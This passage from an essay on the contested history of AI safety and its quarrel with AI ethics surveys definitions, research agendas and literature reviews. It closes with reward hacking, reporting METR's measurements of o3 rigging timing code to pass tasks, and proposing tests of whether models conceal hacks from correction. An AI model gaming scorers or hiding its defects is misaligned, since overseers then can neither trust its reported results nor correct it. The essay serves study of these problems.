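Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his sympathies are with AI safety, thinks the critics have strayed from the core issue, which is whether the risk exists. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) argues that it does, on much the same grounds as Bostrom, and adds that people may build a dangerous machine fairly soon. Whether that argument is sound does not depend on its origins, including what Bostrom read in the 1990s.

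Judging ideas by their origins would also discredit some research in AI ethics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published about the paper, recommends an article by Aubrey Clayton on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton pioneered correlation, which researchers in AI ethics now use to show that an algorithm discriminates, but his eugenics doesn't make their findings false.

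Häggström doesn't keep entirely to his own rule. He finds that AI ethicists rarely explain why they think the arguments for existential risk fail, infers that they have no strong objections, and then looks for psychological reasons why they dismiss them. He gives his own arguments first, but he is still using the critics' method against them.

A belief's origin can still matter when people accept it on trust. Suppose n forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and their errors have a correlation of ρ because they read the same forum. Their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. If ρ is 0.5, twenty forecasters are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only about two. Ahmed and her colleagues were therefore right to treat forecasting as part of the culture. The shutdown-button theorems don't have this problem,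 because anyone can check the proofs.

The critics also tend to treat people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan replies that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives, yet Gebru and Torres place both men in the bundle. Brennan grants that the label describes something real, because the two men share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything but share assumptions about democracy that would have to be explained to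 a medieval peasant.

Brennan, like Häggström, thinks the real dispute is factual. Someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, and someone who doesn't will not, whatever either believes about future generations. This argument works for people who expect the danger soon, but less well for those who think the risk is tiny, because a very small chance of extinction matters much more to a person who counts trillions of future lives.

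Critics also disagree about the field's origins. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, draws on Ahmed and her colleagues but traces the worry about extinction to both transhumanism and cybernetics. Wang quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that come to dominate people. Neither of the two accounts of the field's founding includes Wiener, whose argument was about machines that outrun their designers, not about improving the human race.

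Many safety researchers never joined any of these communities. "Concrete Problems" was written partly by people who had run into distributional shift in their own speech recognisers, and Yarin Gal told people he did not work on existential safety. Taking a grant does not mean a researcher shares the funder's views. Ahmed said even some regulars told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

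### Money, venues and who gets heard

These replies address whether the field's claims are true, but they don't answer the complaint that its history has affected who receives money and attention. The funders Transformer describes became interested in AI through effective altruism, and a young researcher who shares that background will find it easier to reach them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring, told Transformer that friends don't have to be vetted the way strangers do.

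The critics also struggled to get their papers published, and Burrell assembled the special issue from such papers. Her fellow editor Jacob Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had objected to papers that named power or seemed negative about the community. The editors then had the contributors review one another's work. This may have rescued good papers, but it also meant that sympathetic readers checked the critics' arguments, which is the same problem Transformer criticizes in AI safety.

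People in AI ethics often say that AI safety takes attention their own work needs. Häggström writes that safety would gain at the expense of ethics if the public had a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, but that interest in one danger may make people more interested in all of them, in which case ethics could gain too. He cites a 2023 study that found ethics received more attention and resources in the months after two famous open letters on extinction, and an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety became more willing to support work on ethics. He considers neither conclusive.

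Silva and Oduro give relevant figures, although they don't use them this way. The three ethics conferences published 138 papers in 2020 (2.0 per cent of all the papers that year) and 459 in 2025 (2.3 per cent). Over the same period, the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 to roughly 1,300. At least in publishing, safety therefore overtook ethics without the ethics conferences shrinking. The figures don't cover grants or meetings with ministers, and some papers at the ethics conferences may now be about safety.

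### Two wider definitions

Other writers reject both starting points by defining AI safety differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, thought that discussion of AI safety had narrowed to extinction, so they examined what peer-reviewed research covered. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with designing, training, operating or removing a system. They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

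They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which included work on corrigibility. Words that appeared together in the abstracts formed four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, the accuracy of classifiers, and adversarial attacks. The number of publications grew steadily from 2016, which they attributed partly to deep learning.

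Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety has its roots in the work that made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safer, and is a natural extension of it. An introduction based on their account would open with those industries, go on to robustness and control, present extinction as one concern among several, and mention Yudkowsky late, if at all.

The review supports its claim about current research better than its claim about the field's roots. A search for "robust" will find research on robustness, and a search of academic databases will miss LessWrong and most of what MIRI published itself. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the second limit. They also infer that one line of research came from another because the two are similar. For instance, they compare adversarial attacks to cybersecurity, but Szegedy and colleagues had not presented adversarial examples as a security problem.

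These critics want a wider field partly for strategic reasons. They fear that a field identified with extinction will put off researchers, mislead the public and make people who doubt the danger resist safety measures. Hendrycks left extinction implicit in 2021 for much the same reasons, but it was still his main concern, while these critics want it to be one concern among several.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini define the field by its purpose. On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think most researchers would accept this definition if asked, but argue that researchers use a narrower one in practice. For example, researchers treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, although it plainly aims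 to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which definition people should use, regardless of which one they use now. They prefer theirs because it would make people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, who gets funding and whom politicians consult. They want researchers who study social harms to take part in the same conversations as those who study catastrophe.

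Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which is how Hendrycks's textbook treats it and close to what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recommend. Textbooks based on the two wider definitions would therefore have different first chapters. One based on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's would begin with harms, from a biased face-recognition system to a bioweapon, and its history would include the people who first measured bias. Gebru, who co-wrote a well-known 2018 study of how face-analysis software fails on darker-skinned women, would count as an AI safety researcher.

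Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test gives odd results when applied to the past, because it depends on researchers' aims. Shimodaira's work on covariate shift would fall outside the field, since he wanted better statistics, and so would the first work on adversarial examples. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on harmful software agents would fall inside it, although it appeared six years before the Singularity Institute was founded. By this definition, both accounts start too late, and the machine-learning account loses much of the early work it traces the field to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cite "Concrete Problems" as close to their own view, but their definition is wider, since that paper covers only accidents.

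### Safety and ethics in 2026

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon researchers who wrote the 2025 review, returned to the quarrel in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They describe four ways the two sides deal with each other. The sides can try to discredit one another, refuse to engage, share conferences while talking past one another, or look for problems that both need to solve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last, which they call critical bridging, and see opportunities for it in transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

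They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences that began in 2018, two years after "Concrete Problems". Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI, to the 383 they already had. The earlier papers make up about a fifth of the new set, which suggests that a search of academic databases had missed many, although some of the additions are newer than that search.

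The paper says little about how AI ethics or AI safety began, but it warns against bad histories. It notes that radical critics sometimes attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, and that people who refuse to engage can come to believe that everyone in safety is a committed longtermist or that ethics is only about fair algorithms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead find a difference in outlook. Ethics researchers have mostly dealt with injustice and harms that are already visible, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. They chose not to study the two communities or their worldviews because they thought this would take anthropological or sociological research. Ahmed and her colleagues had begun that kind of research, but only on the safety community.

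## What each account implies about how to do research

Newcomers also learn from a field's history what its research should look like. Students will expect arguments and theorems if they learn that AI safety began with arguments about superintelligence, and experiments if they learn that it began with classifiers that failed on unfamiliar data. In July 2016, five weeks after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, MIRI compared that paper with its own 2014 agenda. MIRI's agenda started with the least understood long-term problems, because those probably needed the most work and were most likely to change how researchers saw everything else. "Concrete Problems" started with the long-term problems that applied best to existing systems, because other AI researchers could most easily connect those to their own work.

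Both accounts are reasonable places to start, but they lead researchers to differ in what they study, what they accept as evidence, where they publish and how they judge progress.

### Ideal agents and trained models

In the rationalist account, researchers mostly study a machine that nobody has built. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains that people could hardly begin to align a smarter-than-human system without a working design for one, so MIRI chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. MIRI also left out problems that researchers could hand over to earlier, weaker AI systems.

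The best-known ideal agent came from a university, though. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in the early 2000s, considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A theorem about AIXI holds whatever technology people use, which helps anyone who doesn't know how advanced AI will work, but it may be of little use for understanding a real machine. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) points out that standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would always know the 50th digit of pi, but a real machine is unsure until it calculates the digit.

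In 2016 researchers at MIRI found a way to assign sensible probabilities to claims like that one before anyone has worked them out. Researchers in this tradition often make progress this way, by dropping a false assumption from a theory and showing that they can still prove something useful.

In the machine-learning account, researchers study existing models and count a better score as progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) takes this further than most work, because AI agents do the research. Four agents write a shared survey of existing methods. Five more, each running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then try to fix the same fault in a target model. Each of the five reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper on the one it ranks highest. Once a monitor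 approves the code, the agent trains the target model, and a separate evaluator scores the result on test data the agents can't access. The agents repeat this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising, and the best method on the leaderboard is selected.

The procedure needs a benchmark for the fault first, and the title limits the claim of success to "well-characterized" failures. Nobody could have applied it to the shutdown-button problem in 2015. Benchmark scores can also mislead. Roytburg and Miller note in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that critics call it "safetywashing" when benchmarks replace a judgement about whether a system's behaviour is acceptable.

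Researchers also differ in where they publish. About half of those who answered a 2022 survey regarded the Alignment Forum as their main outlet, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post. Machine-learning researchers prefer conferences, where papers are reviewed before publication. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers, partly because preprints, which are posted before any review, might not represent a community fairly. "Concrete Problems" started the machine-learning account, but it came out as a preprint, so their rule would have excluded it whatever its date. It therefore fails one of the tests that supposedly define that account's method. It also proposes experiments but reports none of its own.

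### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI's second agenda fits poorly with the idea that each history has its own method. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) described eight topics that they thought machine-learning researchers could work on straight away. MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on them. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a set of workshop slides from ten days after the announcement, listed the assumptions behind this plan, namely that future AI systems might be much like present ones and that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon.

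MIRI published a chart that matched the topics of its two agendas with those of "Concrete Problems", and warned that some of the matches were very rough. The table lists the main matches.

| MIRI, 2014 | MIRI, 2016 | "Concrete Problems" |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Generalizable environmental goals | Reward hacking |
| Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Distributional shift |
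| Domesticity | Impact measures | Negative side effects |
| No match | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| No match | No match | Safe exploration |
| Decision theory, logical uncertainty | No match | No match |

Four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" have a counterpart in MIRI's 2016 agenda. Taylor and colleagues wrote that ambiguity identification and distributional shift posed the same underlying technical challenge. They also wrote that conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", had inspired some of their topics. One of their examples was an old story about an army that built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did well, but researchers then noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. Either account could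 use the story, although people often retell it without good evidence that it happened.

Their treatment of reward hacking shows how MIRI worked when it turned to machine learning. Suppose people want a system to put a sandwich in a room. They show it a state of the world, G, that certainly contains a sandwich, and ask it to bring about a similar state. To measure similarity, a function φ reduces each state to a short list of features. The value of a state S is then:

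U(S) = −(distance between φ(S) and φ(G))

In a simplified version, φ records only whether the camera image shows a sandwich and whether the scale shows the right weight. G scores (1, 1). A real sandwich scores (1, 1), and so does a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera with a rock on the scale. Both have a value of 0, the highest possible, so the value doesn't favor the real one. Taylor and colleagues suggested choosing features that help predict what the system would observe later. If φ also records whether the object would still look like a sandwich after the camera moved, the real one scores (1, 1, 1), the fake scores (1, 1, 0), and the fake's value drops to −1.

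That repair fails if the system can plug its sensors into a simulated world, because the simulation will show a sandwich from every angle and score (1, 1, 1). Taylor and colleagues replied that just before entering the simulation, the system could have looked around and found no sandwich. If φ can change only slowly, the simulated state has to score close to the state before it, and therefore far from G. They called the idea worth exploring and said it needed formal and experimental work.

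The system in this example uses machine learning, but the reasoning is MIRI's. Taylor and colleagues imagine a smarter system, find where their fix would fail, and revise it, all without building anything. They reject any solution that depends on the system not discovering some fact. People who work with current models would find this rule strict, since many working safeguards depend on the system not knowing something.

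They also wanted guarantees that few engineers would ask for, such as that a system "makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. An average score gives no such guarantee. A system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time should get about ten of 10,000 independent decisions wrong, and its chance of getting none wrong is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who counts progress in benchmark points and someone who wants no serious mistakes can therefore disagree about whether an improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent matters.

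### Nine agendas side by side

Two years later Everitt and colleagues at the Australian National University surveyed research on the safety of AGI and drew a diagram connecting nine research agendas. The diagram includes both of MIRI's agendas, the one in "Concrete Problems", a set of test problems from DeepMind, and a Berkeley agenda in which they said the connection to AGI had "all but vanished". They had to infer three of the nine agendas from institutions' recent papers, so those parts of the diagram are their own interpretation.

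They grouped the problems by subject, so problems from both histories appear in the same group. Value specification, the problem of giving a system the right goals, includes Bostrom's book, reward gaming and side effects. Corrigibility includes MIRI's shutdown problem and a DeepMind problem about interrupting a system safely. Another group includes safe exploration, distributional shift and an engineering problem from Berkeley about how a system can keep learning after release.

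The two kinds of evidence do not divide neatly between the two groups of people in the review either, even if most people preferred one kind. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel combined proofs with experiments on simulated terrain. In 2017 Guy Katz and others extended a standard optimisation algorithm to prove facts about trained neural networks, and used it to check networks with 300 units in 8 layers. Armstrong's mathematical idea of making an agent indifferent to interruption led to altered versions of popular learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent people from interrupting them.

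Everitt and colleagues wrote their review to help new researchers enter the field and to give traditional AI researchers an overview of it. The similarities they described between the two lines of research do not show who influenced whom, but a reader who learned the field from the review in 2018 would have encountered both as parts of one subject, with theorems and experiments in the same paragraphs.

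### Counting the methods

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, tried to map the field without choosing its parts in advance. They collected articles about alignment, mainly from the Alignment Forum and the preprint server arXiv. Software turned each article into a list of numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar lists, and a clustering program sorted them into five groups. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the same groups and adds typical research for each.

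- Agent alignment concerns systems that learn to act in a simulated or real environment. It includes safe reinforcement learning.
- Foundational work develops theories of agency and decision-making, including MIRI's.
- Tool alignment concerns systems that classify, predict or generate things without acting as agents. It includes adversarial training, interpretability and scalable oversight.
- Governance concerns rules and institutions.
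- Value alignment concerns how to find out what people prefer and stop systems from acting against it.

The map partly supports the idea of two methods. Most of the theory was on the forum and most of the applied work was on arXiv, so in 2022 place and method did tend to go together. Problems did not divide the same way. Yudkowsky was writing about human values in 2004, but value alignment is a separate group from foundational work, and much of its research uses machine learning. Scalable oversight, which came from Christiano's blog, is in the same group as adversarial training, which came from image classifiers. The map has five groups, but the clustering program could have produced more or fewer with different settings. Kirchner and colleagues also cautioned that articles in one group need not share a method.

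The results of a literature survey depend on which research it covers. None of the four clusters that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found in peer-reviewed research is about the foundations of agency. The cluster on classifiers includes older techniques, such as support vector machines and random forests, that neither account of the field's origins mentions.

By 2025 the forum was no longer a good guide to method. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which Arb Research posted on LessWrong, lists papers and posts under dozens of research agendas. Its entries add up to 65 under theory, 183 under tests of models' abilities and behaviour, and 202 under interpretability, so theory makes up about one in seven of the entries in those three parts. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda, and one entry can appear under more than one. A commenter whose group the review covered also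 reported that three papers listed in the group's section did not exist and that a language model had probably made up their titles. That section is not one of the three counted here, but the commenter could not tell how many others had the same fault.

Newer research still addresses the older questions, and a researcher who runs experiments on language models can be working on a problem that Bostrom or Yudkowsky would recognise. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website that goes with the post, also sorts the agendas by which problems from an "orthodox" list they might help to solve. By the reviewers' estimate, 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction.

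### Reward hacking, from a thought experiment to a percentage

In the 1950s, experimenters found that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to receive a current. Science-fiction writers imagined people doing the same and called them wireheads, and AI researchers borrowed the word for a machine that tampers with its own reward.

The early theorists disagreed about whether advanced machines would do this. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would protect its utility function, whereas Ring and Orseau argued in 2011 that an ideal reinforcement learner would use its delusion box. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of agent. Everitt and colleagues report three conditions under which Omohundro's argument holds. First, the agent must plan with a model of the world and judge future outcomes by its present utility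 function. Second, it must foresee how changing itself would alter its behaviour. Third, the utility function must not itself favour such changes. Many ordinary reinforcement learners fail the first condition, because they learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, without modelling the world.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues broadened the definition of reward hacking to include systems that do not tamper with their reward signal, or even have any way of reaching it. The boat that circled a lagoon collecting points was reward hacking under this definition, but it was not wireheading, because it did not change its score counter. That summer, Taylor and colleagues still used "reward hacking" for a system that takes control of the mechanism dispensing its reward, so two groups that talked to each other were using the same term in a broad and a narrow sense.

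By 2025 evaluators could count how often commercial models got their scores by exploiting the scoring code or the set-up of a task. In June of that year METR reported on runs of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks that it used to measure how well AI systems work on their own. In one case the model had to make a program run faster, and instead it altered the timing so that the program always looked fast. METR found such behaviour in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30.4 per cent) on a small set of machine-learning research tasks. METR thought the likely reason for the gap was that the model could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks but usually had only a description of it in the others.

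A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Claude 4 models took shortcuts and exploited loopholes about two-thirds less often than their predecessor on programming tasks that particularly invite such behaviour. More capable models can therefore cheat less if their developers train them not to. Anthropic and METR each choose their own tasks and decide what to count, so readers can't compare their figures.

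### Who gets the credit

People who hold the rationalist account think these numbers confirm what theorists predicted, that machines would exploit their objectives, which others had called speculative. Those who hold the machine-learning account see an experimental finding. Researchers ran models, noticed a fault, then defined and measured it, all without needing the idea of superintelligence. Some engineers would add that they had expected the fault because of Goodhart's law and the evolved circuit that turned into a radio.

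A real prediction must appear in a text dated before the evidence. It must also name a specific behaviour and the conditions under which that behaviour would not occur, because otherwise no result could count against it.

The texts on reward hacking all pass the test of date but do less well on the other tests. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a reinforcement learner rewarded for its score in a video game would exploit any glitch that raised the score. They added that more capable systems could be less likely to win in the sense people cared about, because "smarter systems can better find loopholes in training procedures and test regimes". This prediction is dated and names a behaviour. But they said only that greater ability can have this effect, so Anthropic's result doesn't contradict them, and almost no other result would. They also cited Tom Murphy's 2013 program for playing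 Nintendo games, which paused *Tetris* forever rather than lose, so reward hacking in fairly weak systems was already known when they wrote.

Ring and Orseau did better at specifying conditions. They compared several ideal agents and found that one seeking knowledge instead of reward would have no use for a device that falsifies its perceptions. But this precise prediction is about ideal agents, which nobody has. The 2025 measurements were of o3, and altering a timer is somewhat different from living in a false world.

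METR's numbers would have been a striking confirmation if a researcher had predicted in 2016 that systems trained on programming tasks with automatic scoring would tamper with the scorer in more than a tenth of runs when they could read its code, and in fewer than one in a hundred when they could not. But METR offered its explanation after seeing the numbers, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. Evaluators could test it by giving the same model the same tasks twice and hiding the scoring code the second time.

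A correct prediction is strong evidence for an account only if the rival account made the outcome much less likely. Suppose that in 2016 someone convinced by Bostrom put the chance of widespread reward hacking by 2025 at 95 per cent, and an engineer who knew Goodhart's law put it at 90. Seeing it happen multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is hardly any evidence.

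Whether a model hides its defects would distinguish the two accounts better. Taylor and colleagues argued that a learner that knows its programmers want to repair its objective has a reason to hide the defect, because its present goals are unlikely to be met once it has new ones. Goodhart's law doesn't imply this. Researchers could tell a model either that its makers will correct any fault they find or that they will leave it alone, and check whether it conceals more hacks in the first case. More concealment wouldn't prove that the model has a goal to protect, because a model may also learn to hide hacks if training rewards every hack that a monitor misses.

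### What a student would miss

A student who had learned only the machine-learning account could reproduce METR's count but would have trouble reading much of the theory in the 2025 review. One agenda there, on "tiling agents", concerns how an aligned system that modifies itself could become unaligned. The papers contain no data set, so a student trained to look for one might conclude that they contain no evidence. The same student might accept a falling rate of reward hacking as good news. Someone who had read Bostrom on the machine that cooperates only as long as cooperating serves its goals would ask whether the model had stopped cheating or had become better at hiding it.

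A student who had learned only the rationalist account would ask that question readily but be much less able to question the 30.4 per cent. If the 128 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 38 per cent. They were not fully independent, since the model attempted the same few tasks many times, so the real uncertainty is larger. The student would also need to notice that the figure applies only to o3 on tasks where it could read the scorer. The rate on the other tasks was 0.7 per cent, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model has a general tendency to cheat in a third of its runs.

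The word "goal" can mislead both students. Taylor and colleagues say that a system "has goals" if it is optimizing some objective function, and in their thought experiments the goal and the function are the same thing. A student of theory may assume, without noticing, that a language model pursues the reward developers used to train it, while a student of benchmarks may never think to ask what it pursues. The model that people use after training usually receives no reward. Experiments have to settle whether it has come to pursue the reward, something that went along with the reward in training, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal.
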